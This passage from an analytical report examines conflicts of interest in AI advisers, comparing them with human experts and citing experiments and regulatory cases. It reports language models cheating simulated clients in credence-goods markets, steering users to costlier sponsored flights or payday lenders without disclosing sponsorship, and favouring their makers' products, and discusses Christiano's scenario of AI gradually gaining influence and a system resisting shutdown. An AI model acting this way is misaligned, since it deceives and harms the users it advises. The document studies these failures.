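| Reputation | Pleased clients return and recommend the expert | Has a counterpart in training on users' ratings |
| Liability | Fear of a lawsuit leads to unnecessary tests | Lacks it, but an owner who can be sued may train the system to be cautious |
| Loyalty | The expert favours an employer, a friend or another client | Has a counterpart in the owner's instructions, and perhaps in leanings from training |
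| Belief | The expert is sincerely wrong | Has it, through errors in training data and in what the system learned from them |

Pay is the clearest difference between human experts and AI advisers. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Lemley and Casey, who observe that robots don't necessarily care about money and will maximise whatever their programmers tell them to. The closest equivalent to a commission for an AI adviser is the score used to train it. If that score is based on whether people accept or approve of the advice, it can reward misleading advice much as a commission does.

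A broker's commission and an AI system's training score affect advice at different times. The commission gives the broker a reason to mislead the client in today's conversation, and that reason disappears when the firm stops paying the commission. Training has usually finished before the client asks anything. A system that learned in training to recommend whatever earned approval may keep doing so until its owner retrains it, even if the owner has already changed the scoring rule. Ending a bad incentive can therefore change a human expert's advice faster than a system's. But a broker may invent new ways to earn the commission, while a system that learned only a habit will repeat it.

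Effort can also set an expert's interests against the client's. A tired doctor may skip part of an examination to avoid the work. A language model doesn't get tired, and a short answer saves its owner money without benefiting the model. But if training rewarded short answers, the model may leave out a warning, and the user, like the doctor's patient, gets incomplete help.

Career and liability concerns are mostly about the future, and for these the difference between an AI system and its owner matters. A junior analyst may copy the consensus because being wrong alone is worse for a career than being wrong with others. Something similar can happen with an AI adviser even if no single version of it anticipates the consequences of being wrong. If owners withdraw versions that make conspicuous mistakes, the remaining versions will tend to be conventional. Likewise, an adviser that tells every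 patient with a headache to see a doctor may have learned this from examples that the owner's lawyers preferred, without itself fearing a lawsuit.

It is less clear whether AI systems share the problem of divided loyalty. The law expects a human adviser to put the client first. Kolt notes that private companies build the most advanced systems, and that these systems do not by default show such loyalty to users, even if they are not serving themselves. How the owner's income affects the advice has more to do with the owner than with the system's goals. But some leanings may not come from instructions, such as the leaning towards the company that makes them that Betley and colleagues found in Claude models. In a human employee we would call that loyalty to the firm, but a model might be responding only to the company's name.

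An AI adviser fully shares only one of these causes, mistaken belief. Kolt argues that harm from AI systems often comes from a lack of competence, whereas the usual remedies for human agents address motivation. The Canadian portfolios show that this distinction matters for human advisers too, since removing commissions would not by itself change the mind of an adviser who personally buys the funds they recommend.

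Self-interest can also shape what advisers believe. Fund companies have a reason to publish favourable material about actively managed funds, and advisers who are paid to sell those funds may come to believe it. A language model trained on what these companies and advisers wrote could learn to recommend the same funds. Its advice would then reflect other people's commissions, even though it earns none and has no wish to sell anything.

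### Which safeguards carry over

Many protections against bad human advice work by threatening something the expert values. Kolt lists dismissal, financial penalties, loss of a licence, criminal liability and damage to reputation. An AI system has no licence to lose, and by default it does not value money or freedom, so these threats give it no reason to advise well. Giving it such values would make matters worse, because a system that cared about its own resources would have a conflict of interest with every client, and one that valued its freedom might resist being shut down.

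The same threats can still influence the system's owner, who can lose money and customers and can retrain the system in response. This helps the client only if someone notices the bad advice, traces it to the system and finds a change in training that corrects it. A dentist who fears losing a licence, by contrast, can simply stop recommending unnecessary fillings.

Disclosure is a common alternative to penalties. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the client knows the adviser's bias exactly and allows for it correctly, but real clients may not. In an experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, clients estimated the value of a jar of coins that they saw only briefly and from a distance, with help from advisers who had a closer look. Some advisers earned more when the client's estimate was accurate, and others when it was high. The advisers who earned more from high estimates exaggerated more when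 they had to disclose this than when they kept it secret. Clients discounted the advice, but not by enough, and ended up worse off than without the disclosure.

Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons for the extra exaggeration. Advisers may feel less guilty once the client has been warned, and they may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect. Neither reason applies to a system with a fixed bias, so telling clients about the bias should not make its advice worse. Whether the warning helps depends on how precise it is. A doctor who is told that the system recommends drug A twice as often as the guidelines do has some basis for deciding how much to discount its advice, which a warning that it "may favour drug A" does not provide. A system that adjusts its advice to the client's reaction could behave more like the human advisers if its instructions mentioned the warning.

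The greatest advantage of an AI adviser is that it is easier to test. Mullainathan and colleagues needed actors and hundreds of appointments, and no adviser could meet the same client twice without remembering the first visit. A tester can give an AI system the same case thousands of times, changing only the client's income or the commission on a fund, and start each conversation with no memory of the others. A researcher comparing busy dentists with idle ones has to assume that they are otherwise alike, whereas a tester can tell the same AI system that the practice is busy in one run and idle in the next. This works only if the test resembles real use closely enough that the system behaves the same way in both.

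Repeated testing also offers something close to the promise that the biased dentist could not make. If the owner freezes a system and its instructions, outsiders can test it on many questions before any client relies on it. They cannot test every question, and the results no longer apply once the owner changes the model or adds an instruction, so clients would need some assurance that they are using the version the outsiders tested.

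Copying has a serious drawback, however. A single trained system can advise any number of people, as Kolt notes, so one error can reach all of them. Copying also weakens second opinions. If a quarter of dentists would recommend an unnecessary filling and a patient picks two at random, the chance that both recommend it is only about one in 16. If an AI system has learned to recommend the filling for this kind of patient, another copy will usually recommend it too.

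Consulting several experts can deter lying as well as catch random errors. In an arrangement Wolitzky describes, a client asks two biased experts the same question. If they agree, the client follows the advice, and if they disagree, the client does something that both of them dislike. Neither expert then gains by lying while the other is honest. But two copies of an AI system that has learned to overstate would both overstate, and the client would see agreement. Systems from different companies are better checks on each other, but less so if they learned from much the same text. Copying does benefit clients when an owner corrects an error, because the correction reaches every copy, whereas a large group of human experts can't be retrained so quickly.

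### Does economics already cover the problem?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks AI's similarity to human agents should make people less worried about it. *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, responds to a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano in which AI systems become very good at whatever is easy to measure. Advisers, for instance, persuade investors that their money has had an impact when it has not. Systems that seek influence spread, and people gradually lose control.

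Hanson replied that this is an extreme version of ordinary agency failure. When a principal cannot see everything an agent knows and does, the agent can earn extra, which economists call agency rent. He thinks rents and losses plausibly grow roughly in line with the value of the work. Suppose an adviser adds $100 of value and bad incentives waste $10 of it. If another adviser adds $200, bad incentives might waste $20, and the client's gain still doubles from $90 to $180. Christiano's scenario, as Hanson read it, requires losses to grow so much faster than gains that clients end up worse off than with no adviser.

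Hanson also pointed out that economists have found that agency problems get worse with hidden information, noisy outcomes and agents who can easily coordinate, among other things, but not with more intelligent agents. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents and still predict modest losses. He gave the example of a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs help running a kingdom. It is far from obvious that the child would do better with stupider advisers. He therefore argued that those who think AI is different need to show why. He added that even severe problems would not justify working on them long before anyone knew the details, but this point is much weaker now that AI advisers are widely used.

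Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined the same economic literature and concluded that it provides little evidence either way. Christiano told them that his scenario does not require unusually large rents, because ordinary rents could let AI systems accumulate influence, and the main harm would come later, when they used it. Economic models measure how much an agent can extract from a task, not what it does with the gains, just as a model of wages would not predict that an employee will buy a gun with them.

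Carlier and Davidson also object to the models' assumptions. Most models assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, but many fears about AI concern actions that nobody anticipated. Leaving such actions out of a model doesn't show that they are unlikely, and when a modeler adds them, the results tend to reflect the modeler's own assumptions. They also found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Most models assume that courts will enforce contracts, and small changes to the set-up often change a model's conclusions. Carlier and Davidson still thought that economists could usefully extend the models, for example to study whether competition between easily copied AI systems would keep rents low.

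Hanson's point about intelligence holds up well for advice. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the dentist and the patient are both perfectly rational, and the size of the dentist's bias limits how much the patient can learn. A cleverer dentist with the same bias and the same information would do no more harm. But this result depends on the patient being perfectly rational, which illustrates Carlier and Davidson's point about assumptions. Such a patient responds only to the information in a message, so a warm tone or a frightening story would have no effect. The language models that Williams and colleagues trained on users' ratings learned to encourage harmful choices in the users who rewarded that encouragement. When wording can influence people beyond the information it carries, a biased adviser who is more skilled with words can do more harm with the same bias.

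The economic models also assume that the agent's goals are known, usually more money and less effort. That assumption is reasonable for an estate agent, so Levitt and Syverson could predict the direction of the distortion before looking at any sales. An auditor can use the training score as a guide to a trained system's goals, but the system may have learned something else that scored just as well. An auditor who tests only for distortions that a human expert would have reason to produce could therefore miss those caused by training.

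## Experiments that put language models in the position of a self-interested expert

Researchers have tested language models for the distortions that economists expect of human experts. They had models play sellers in a laboratory market where they could profit by cheating, and compared their behavior with that of people who had played the same game. These experiments show how models behave when given a seller's incentives, but they provide less evidence on whether an adviser without those incentives would have any reason to cheat.

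### A market in which cheating pays

Sellers in this market offer credence goods, such as repairs or medical treatment. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) explains three ways of cheating, using the example of a car with a leaking cooler. A mechanic undertreats by replacing only a gasket when the car needs a new cooler, so the leak will return. The mechanic overtreats by replacing the whole cooler when a gasket would do, and overcharges by fitting a gasket but billing for a cooler.

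Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, built the standard laboratory version, in which four experts compete for four clients. Each client is equally likely to have a big or a small problem, and only the expert can tell which. The full treatment costs the expert 6 and solves either problem, while the cheap treatment costs 2 and solves only the small one. Solving the problem is worth 10 to the client, who gets nothing if it remains unsolved. The experts post a price for each treatment, in whole numbers from 1 to 11. Each client then picks an expert or stays out and receives 1.6. Clients who pick an expert must accept whatever treatment and bill they are given.

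If there are no rules against cheating, a selfish expert gives everyone the cheap treatment and charges everyone the higher price, *p*. Clients who foresee this know that the treatment will work only half the time, so they expect to gain

½(10 − *p*) + ½(0 − *p*) = 5 − *p*.

Staying out is worth 1.6, so they accept no price above 3.4, which in whole numbers means 3. At that price an expert earns 1 per client, and at 2 the expert would earn nothing, so competition pushes the price down to 3 and no further. Each client gains 2 on average, and the eight players together earn 12. Honest treatment would cost 4 on average and solve every problem, for a total of 24, so cheating destroys half the possible gain. (In Dulleck and colleagues' own version, experts without clients also receive 1.6. This makes 3 only the most likely price, which each expert posts about 84% of the time.)

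Either of two rules should restore the full 24. Under a liability rule, experts must solve the client's problem. They can still overcharge, but this only moves money from client to expert, and competition should bring the higher price down to 5. Under a billing rule, clients can see which treatment they received, and experts must charge the price for it. Experts should then post prices of 3 and 7, which earn them 1 on either treatment, so they have no reason to give the wrong one.

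Dulleck and colleagues tested these predictions on 936 students, who played for 16 rounds. With competition and no rules, experts undertreated 73% of big problems, and the overcharging rate was 79%. Clients nevertheless bought treatment 73% of the time, at an average price of 5.35. The liability rule worked about as well as predicted, but under the billing rule experts still undertreated 53% of big problems.

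Behavior varied widely from person to person, which the averages don't show. In a version without competition or rules, more than a quarter of the experts cheated in every round, and about as many gave the right treatment in every round.

### Claude as the expert

Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, ran a one-round version with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, people, or both. When models played every part, Erlei either gave the expert no objective in its prompt or told it to care only about its own payoff, only about fairness between the two players, or only about their joint payoff.

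In these all-model markets, every client bought when the liability rule applied, and none did otherwise. The experts still had to decide how they would treat any client who came. Without rules, experts told to care about their own payoff always planned to undertreat and overcharge, and those given no objective also tended strongly to cheat. Experts told to care about fairness or joint payoff planned mostly honest treatment.

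Those instructions did not always make the experts honest. Under the billing rule, fairness experts still undertreated about half of the big problems. Under the liability rule, joint-payoff experts overcharged 92% of the time. Overcharging leaves the joint payoff unchanged, so these experts were still following their instruction.

Human experts were more honest than Claude was when given no objective. Only 15–20% chose to overcharge, and about 30% planned to cheat at least one of four possible clients. Without rules, 66% of human clients approached a human expert. How badly a model compares with people depends partly on which people are tested. People cheated much less in this study than in the earlier laboratory market, though the two studies measured overcharging differently. Erlei's participants also played each version only once and had to pass a comprehension test that excluded about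 60% of applicants.

In the experiment with human clients, Claude played the expert for a person who kept its earnings, and it was instructed to maximise them. Without rules, it cheated every client, and only 44% of clients approached it. Clients earned a total of 3.6 per market, compared with 7.4 when the experts were human, while experts earned 5.2 instead of 3.2. Adding records of 300 earlier human decisions to Claude's prompt led it to raise its higher price from 5 to 7. Experts then earned 9.3, and clients lost 0.3. Under the liability rule, about 78% of clients approached an expert, whether the experts were human or Claude.

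Under the billing rule, with the human records in its prompt, Claude posted prices of 4 and 8, which earned it 2 whichever treatment it gave. Clients approached it as often as they approached human experts, perhaps because such prices remove the reason to cheat. But Claude still gave everyone the cheap treatment. An expert that cared only about money would have had no reason to prefer either treatment, so Claude's consistent choice looks more like a habit of cutting costs than a calculation.

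### Letting experts choose and disclose the objective

In Erlei's mixed markets, human experts could make their own decisions or delegate them to Claude. Most delegated, and more did so when they could also choose Claude's objective. A small majority of those who delegated chose an objective that took the client's payoff into account, although they did not know that clients might see it. The table gives results for the markets without rules, with earnings shown per person.

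| Claude's objective | Clients could see it | Clients who approached an expert | Client's earnings | Expert's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the expert's own payoff | No | 70% | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Always the expert's own payoff | Yes | 56% | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Chosen by the expert | No | 66% | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Chosen by the expert | Yes | 80% | 2.9 | 1.5 |

When experts could choose their model's objective but clients could not see it, 53% of clients went to an own-payoff model, probably because it posted lower prices. When clients could see the objectives, that share fell to 11%, and the share going to joint-payoff models rose from 20% to 58%. Disclosure therefore made it profitable to run an adviser that took clients' interests into account.

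Disclosure worked because the stated objectives were true and the model acted on them. In an ordinary market, an expert could claim to care about clients but still use a model that maximizes the expert's own payoff. Experts in the experiment earned the most, 1.9 each, when all the models were selfish and clients could not see the models' objectives. Those clients averaged 1.2, less than the 1.6 they would have received by staying out of the market.

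### GPT-5.1 over one round and over 16

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) repeated the all-model experiment with GPT-5.1 and the same four kinds of prompt. In one-round markets without rules, own-payoff experts and experts with no objective always planned to give the cheap treatment and charge the higher price. Clients bought only from joint-payoff experts, whose average prices were 2 and 6.

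The researchers then ran 16-round markets, in which prices fell and most clients began to buy. In some markets clients could recognise an expert they had used before, and in others the experts were anonymous. The table shows how often experts cheated in completed sales, alongside the figures for the students in Dulleck and colleagues' experiment.

| Type of cheating and market | People | No objective | Own payoff | Fairness | Joint payoff |
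|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undertreatment, anonymous | 73% | 100% | 100% | 2% | 6% |
| Undertreatment, recognisable | 64% | 87% | 100% | 5% | 3% |
| Undertreatment, anonymous, billing rule | 53% | 100% | 97% | 0% | 3% |
| Undertreatment, recognisable, billing rule | 36% | 99% | 100% | 2% | 13% |
| Overcharging, anonymous | 79% | 62% | 99% | 4% | 7% |
| Overcharging, recognisable | 62% | 100% | 95% | 21% | 7% |
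| Overtreatment, anonymous | 8% | 0% | 0% | 26% | 9% |
| Overtreatment, recognisable | 10% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 32% |

Instructing experts to consider fairness or joint payoff nearly ended undertreatment, but it also led them to give more clients a treatment they did not need. An expert told to be fair has a reason to do this because, at the prices these experts charged, the client gains more than the expert when a cheap treatment works, and providing a costlier one can reduce the gap. The fairness instruction made experts care about an equal split, which is different from wanting to give the right treatment.

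The models behaved little better when clients could recognise them. Experts with no objective undertreated somewhat less but overcharged more. Part of the reason is that the clients, also GPT-5.1, mostly looked for low prices and kept returning to experts who had cheated them. Human clients in the student experiment reacted more strongly, at least in markets without competition or a liability rule. They bought 57% of the time after a successful treatment but only 32% after being undertreated. A model's behaviour towards GPT-5.1 clients may therefore be a poor guide to how it would treat people who can stop buying.

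Low prices also made cheating less costly to clients. In anonymous markets without rules, clients of experts with no objective earned 1.61 per round, compared with 1.21 for the human clients, even though the models undertreated more often. Joint-payoff experts charged even less, so they lost money. A price only moves money between the players and doesn't change their joint payoff, so these experts had no reason to cover their own costs.

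### A seller's role or a standing motive

The own-payoff results show mainly that models follow instructions. Other experiments also give the model a selfish motive in the prompt. In *The Point of No Return* (2026), one prompt casts the model as a "self-interested commission-based financial advisor" whose goal is to maximise commissions. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), nine models instructed to maximise their own outcome broke public promises about 57% of the time. Prompts like these are enough to explain why an adviser given one would cheat.

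The results from experts given no objective are more informative, because the models cheated even without an instruction to be selfish. But the rest of the prompt still encouraged them to act like sellers. It listed the payoffs, instructed the model to stay in character, find a strategy and plan ahead, and stated that Player A had no legal obligation to solve Player B's problem. GPT-5.1 also received hints about which choices affected its income. A model could reasonably treat the task as a game in which it should try to score highly.

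The neutral labels may also have contributed, since "Player A" lacks the professional duties of a doctor. They cannot be the whole explanation, because Erlei's human experts had the same label and payoffs, and most of them treated their clients honestly. Many people followed a norm of honesty that Claude and GPT-5.1 did not apply unless the prompt mentioned other players' welfare.

If models had a strong selfish motive across situations, it should also appear in simpler games. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (*Benevolent Dictators?*, 2025) gave eight models a sum of money to divide with a powerless stranger. Most models typically split it equally, whereas people keep more than two-thirds on average. When the models did not split the money equally, they usually gave away more than half, though one Qwen model was more often selfish. Longer background instructions, such as those written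 for commercial chatbots, made several models more generous. The expert-market experiments used different models, so the comparison is indirect, but it counts against the idea that language models generally want money for themselves.

In another experiment, models responded much more mildly to a stated payoff. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, had eight models play the adviser in Crawford and Sobel's game. Every model reported the truth exactly when the prompt gave the adviser no bias. When the prompt gave a bias of, for example, 0.12, the models typically added that amount to the true value, reporting 0.62 instead of 0.5. A client who knew the bias could subtract it, so the exaggeration gained the adviser nothing.

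Telling these models to be honest, or to maximise their payoff, made almost no difference, whereas in the expert markets a single sentence changed the results greatly. This may be because the models pursued whatever payoff the prompt gave them. The honesty instruction left the adviser's biased payoff in place, while the instructions about fairness and joint payoff replaced the expert's objective with one that included the client.

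That reading fits most of these results better than a standing wish to profit at clients' expense. It is only partly reassuring, because it means a description of who earns what can be enough to make a model cheat, without any instruction to be selfish. The expert-market evidence for this comes from only two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024 and GPT-5.1 from 2025, and later models may respond differently.

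### What a test of a purpose-built adviser would need

In the expert markets, the models set their own prices, which determined which kind of cheating would be profitable. A tester could set the prices instead. Suppose the billing rule applies and the cheap treatment always sells for 3, for a profit of 1. The tester could then distinguish three kinds of expert by changing only the price of the full treatment.

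| Price of full treatment | Profit on it | Expert that steers by income | Expert with a habit of giving the cheap treatment | Honest expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1 | Gives everyone the cheap treatment | Gives everyone the cheap treatment | Gives each client the treatment needed |
| 7 | 1 | Is indifferent | Gives everyone the cheap treatment | Gives each client the treatment needed |
| 9 | 3 | Gives everyone the full treatment | Gives everyone the cheap treatment | Gives each client the treatment needed |

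In the billing-rule markets without competition, Dulleck and colleagues found that the students playing experts did not overtreat at prices of 7 and 8, where the cheap treatment was much more profitable. At prices of 4 and 8, where both treatments earned the same profit, the students overtreated 38% of the clients with small problems.

Even with fixed prices, this experiment would test how a model behaves as a seller. To find out whether an AI medical adviser has a goal of its own, the tester should use the system's real instructions and ordinary patient cases for which doctors already know the right treatment. The prompt should not assign the system a character or any earnings. The tester would then vary whatever the system might have learned to seek in training, such as approval or return visits. If a case must mention money, the profit could go to the system's owner in some runs and to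 an unrelated company in others. A system that favours the profitable drug in both sets of runs may just be reacting to the mention of profit.

The tester would also need many wordings of each case. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) examined how often models follow a choice that the prompt has already filled in. Rewording the line presenting that choice could move the same model from rarely following it to often doing so, and the wording mattered more than which model was tested. An adviser may therefore seem selfish under one prompt and fair under another, and only a difference that persists across wordings would be evidence of something in the system itself.

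The laboratory market also leaves out persuasion, since clients must accept the treatment once they have picked an expert. A test that included persuasion would need to record both which treatment the adviser recommends and how it describes the risks and alternatives, because two advisers could recommend the same drug while only one hid its side effects.

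## How an owner's interests reach the client through the system

An adviser with no goal of its own can still serve its owner's interest, like the medical adviser whose owner had a contract with the manufacturer of drug A. Ordinary software gave such advice long before language models existed, and official records describe two cases in detail.

### Six routes from the owner to the client

An owner can influence advice at any stage, from collecting the training data to displaying the answer.

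| Route | What the owner of the medical adviser could do | Where an investigator could look |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Include the manufacturer's brochures and leave out critical trials | Records of the data set |
| Reward | Give higher scores to answers that sell drug A | Scoring rules and guidance for raters |
| Hidden instructions | Tell the system to mention drug A first | The text of the instructions |
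| Ranking rules | Sort drugs by a measure on which drug A does well | The program's code |
| Paid placement | Sell the manufacturer a place in or beside the answer | Contracts and payments |
| Restrictions | Forbid any mention of a cheaper competitor | The list of forbidden subjects |

Training data can favour a company even if nobody intended it to. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) found that language models almost always recommended well-known brands when the products were otherwise identical. The preference disappeared as soon as the products differed in quality. An owner who wanted to use training data this way would therefore gain most where clients have little other basis for choosing, as with two equivalent painkillers.

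Restrictions are hard for a client to notice because every sentence in the answer may be true. An adviser can also steer clients through the questions it asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines this possibility for shopping assistants. For example, an assistant that asks about comfort but never about budget will tend to recommend expensive products.

### Airline screens that listed the owner's flights first

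In the early 1980s, American travel agents looked up flights on computer reservation systems, most of which belonged to airlines. United owned Apollo and American owned Sabre. These two handled about 70% of the domestic revenue that agents booked, according to *Airline Competition* (1986), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Before 1984, the systems could list their owners' flights first.

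A screen had room for only about seven lines, and travel agents were most likely to book the first flight they saw. The Department of Transportation's *Fair Displays of Airline Services in Computer Reservations Systems (CRSs)* (1997) explains that the first flight often suited the customer best, but that its position alone also brought in bookings. A 1983 analysis for United estimated that putting an agency on United's system, Apollo, rather than another airline's would raise United's revenue by 13%. United later argued that only about half of that increase came from additional ticket sales, and the GAO found too little evidence to determine the amount.

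The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated airlines, concluded that agents and their customers could neither prevent nor offset the bias. Its 1984 rules barred the systems from using an airline's identity to select or rank flights. But the rules covered only each system's main display, so some owners created biased secondary displays. The Department of Transportation, which had taken over from the Board, banned those too in 1992.

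Owners could also choose ranking criteria that looked neutral but favoured their own flights. Apollo gave heavy weight to how close a flight's departure was to the time the traveller requested. If a traveller asked to leave at 9:00, a connecting service that left at 9:05 and took six hours could appear above a single-plane flight that left at 9:40 and took four. Apollo's main US owners, United and US Airways, ran many connecting services through their hubs, so this criterion helped them at the expense of airlines such as Alaska.

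Apollo also ranked connections within one airline above connections between two. Frontier Airlines complained that this hid its flights to Denver, where United operated most of the onward flights. Travellers generally prefer to stay with one airline, though, so the criterion also had a legitimate purpose. In 1997 the Department required every system to offer at least one display without this preference. It postponed a broader rule requiring ranking criteria to relate to what consumers want.

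The US Department of Transportation let its rules on computer reservations systems expire in 2004, mainly because US airlines had sold their systems. *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004) acknowledged that an independent system might still sell a better display position to any airline that paid. The Department's later regulation, *14 CFR Part 256*, prohibits undisclosed display bias and sets minimum disclosures for biased displays.

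### An opioid maker's alerts in doctors' software

Practice Fusion made health records software that also displayed alerts to help doctors decide on treatment. In 2020 the company admitted that it had taken kickbacks from a major opioid company to influence prescriptions. According to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, Practice Fusion asked for nearly $1 million to create an alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids. The opioid company's marketing department paid for the alert and helped design it.

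The government also alleged that Practice Fusion had made similar arrangements for 13 other alerts. It said drug companies had helped choose the guidelines behind alerts, set the criteria for when a doctor would see one and, in some cases, written the text. The alerts did not always reflect accepted medical standards. According to MedCity News' *Practice Fusion allegedly weaponized EHRs in kickback scheme*, the system produced more than 230 million alerts between 2016 and 2019.

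Software like this can simply display certain text whenever a patient's record meets certain criteria. It would display the same text even if the drug company had gone out of business or no doctor ever followed the advice. The people who designed the software had a goal, but the software itself has none, because the effects of its advice make no difference to what it displays.

In both cases a human expert stood between the system and the client but gave the client little protection. Travel agents could not see the flights a display left out. A doctor who wanted the best for a patient could still follow an alert, believing it came from impartial medical guidance.

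### Advertising in chatbots

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT, at first for US users of the free and low-cost plans. The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as promising that "we will not accept money to influence the answer ChatGPT gives you". OpenAI also said it would label ads, keep them apart from answers and show none near sensitive topics such as health and politics.

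By October ChatGPT's ads had reached 89 countries, and OpenAI reported annualised advertising revenue of $1 billion as of 31 August, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). One language model interprets the conversation and suggests possible ads, while a separate system writes the answer. Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that an auction then helps decide which ads appear. According to Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (2026), the selection uses the current topic, the user's general location and device type, and draws on past activity only if the user agrees.

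If the separation between ads and answers works as OpenAI describes, an advertiser cannot buy a sentence in an answer. But the separation applies only when the system answers, and an owner can also influence the system earlier, during training. If a company that sells ads trained its chatbot to increase return visits, the answers could change without any advertiser paying for it. OpenAI says that it optimises answers for helpfulness. Outsiders could look for an effect by asking the same questions many times on accounts with and without ads. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) instead examines who sees the ads.

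Other companies made different choices. Early in 2026, Business Standard's *OpenAI tests ads for ChatGPT users on Free and Go plans* reported that Anthropic had decided to keep Claude free of ads and that Google DeepMind's chief executive had no plans for ads in Gemini. A company that keeps ads apart from answers could also reverse that choice. *Advertising in the Age of AI Conversations*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, describes research with a co-author at Google on how chatbots could time ads and embed them in the conversation.

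### What models do when a sponsor's interest conflicts with the user's

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models that had information about sponsors while advising users. Each model acted as the assistant on a flight-booking site and was encouraged, but not required, to favour certain airlines. The user had two options, and the sponsored flight cost about twice as much. Eighteen of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

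In a second test, the user asked to book with an airline that was not a sponsor. The researchers recorded whether the model mentioned a sponsor's flight and, if so, whether it disclosed the sponsorship. In a third test, a user in financial trouble asked for advice, and the instructions named payday lenders, which offer expensive short-term loans.

| Model | Recommended the dearer sponsored flight | Brought up a sponsor's flight without disclosing the sponsorship | Suggested a payday lender |
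|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 35–38% | 60% or more |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 61–76% | 60% or more |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–99% | 60% or more |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 65–74% | 60% or more |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 95–100% | 0–1% |

The middle column counts only the conversations in which the model brought up the sponsored flight. Its ranges cover richer and poorer users and different amounts of reasoning. Claude 4.5 Opus was the least likely of these models to recommend a sponsored flight, but when it did bring one up, it was the most likely to leave out the sponsorship. How a model handles one kind of conflict is therefore a poor predictor of how it handles another. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights themselves, so fact-checking the answers would not have revealed the problem.

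The View from the Wing blog post *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* objects that the models were only following instructions, that the cheapest flight is not always the best, and that the test is no evidence that these companies' chatbots steer users in practice. These points are fair for the flights but explain less about the loans, because the models were told to promote the lenders only when the user's benefit required it. Claude almost never promoted them, which suggests that a model can follow that condition.

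Wu and colleagues also tested whether the models cared how much the owner earned. Let *s* be the price of the sponsored flight, *c* the price of the cheaper one, *w* the user's wealth and *r* the commission rate. They modelled the probability *P* of recommending the sponsored flight as

ln[*P*/(1 − *P*)] = *α* + *β*(*c* − *s*)/*w* + *γrs*.

Here *α* is the model's general tendency to favour the sponsor, *β* is the weight it gives to the user's extra cost as a share of wealth, and *γ* is the weight it gives to the owner's commission. A system that steered towards its owner's revenue would have a clearly positive *γ*. Most models responded to the user's wealth, but their response to commission was much less consistent. Wu and colleagues warn that some models chose the sponsored flight so often that a higher commission could hardly raise that rate.

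Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated this test on GPT-3.5 Turbo and found rates low enough for an increase to show. For a user with $5,000, the model recommended the sponsored flight 71% of the time at a commission of 1%, 70% at 10% and 71% at 20%, although the owner's commission on a $1,350 ticket would have risen from $13.50 to $270. The user's wealth had a far larger effect. At a commission of 1%, the rate rose from 15% for a user with $500 to 93% for one with $200,000. The model's advice served the owner but did not vary with how much the owner gained, as one would expect if it was following an instruction to favour sponsors.

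Maier and colleagues also tested ten newer open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models recommended the sponsored flight between 17% and 81% of the time, with an average of 47%. That average depends on how the replies are graded, and two other grading models gave averages of 65% and 71% for the same replies. In the payday lender test, which the researchers graded by searching the replies for keywords, the ten models promoted a lender in 958 of 1,000 conversations.

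Instructions to sell also change how a system describes products. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), models instructed to persuade used superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for others. They also added more caveats and warnings to descriptions of the other books. Models that only had to place sponsored books in the conversation described all the books alike. The instruction to persuade therefore seems to have caused the slant, and removing it would probably remove most of the slant.

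Such slants can influence real choices. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* summarises two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 participants, in which a persuasive chatbot led many more people to choose sponsored e-books than ordinary search placement did. People who had talked to the chatbot were not significantly more likely than the others to trade their book for a dollar. They may have been equally satisfied, or a dollar may have been too little to reveal any regret.

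### Whether models favour their own makers

Clients ask AI models which AI product to use, and the companies that make the models sell some of those products. Dubash and Friedler (2026), in *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to rank competing products for tasks such as coding and mathematics, then compared the rankings with benchmark results. On average, the models placed their own makers' products 0.2 positions higher than the benchmarks justified, and OpenAI's models did this most. That average is equivalent to moving up one place in every fifth ranking, which is small for one client but could add up over millions of recommendations.

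The tendency is less clear in other tests. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models overwhelmingly paired positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives. But *Structured but Fragile* (2026) found no such preference when models graded cybersecurity plans. The researchers swapped the names on the plans, so that a model sometimes saw its own name on a competitor's work, and scores did not change on average. A preference in word associations may therefore not affect how a model judges a detailed piece of work.

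Betley and colleagues also asked models how likely language models were to lead to artificial general intelligence by 2035, and varied which company a social media post tagged. Tagging OpenAI did not change the estimates of two GPT models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimate was about 3.9% lower when the post tagged Google, its maker.

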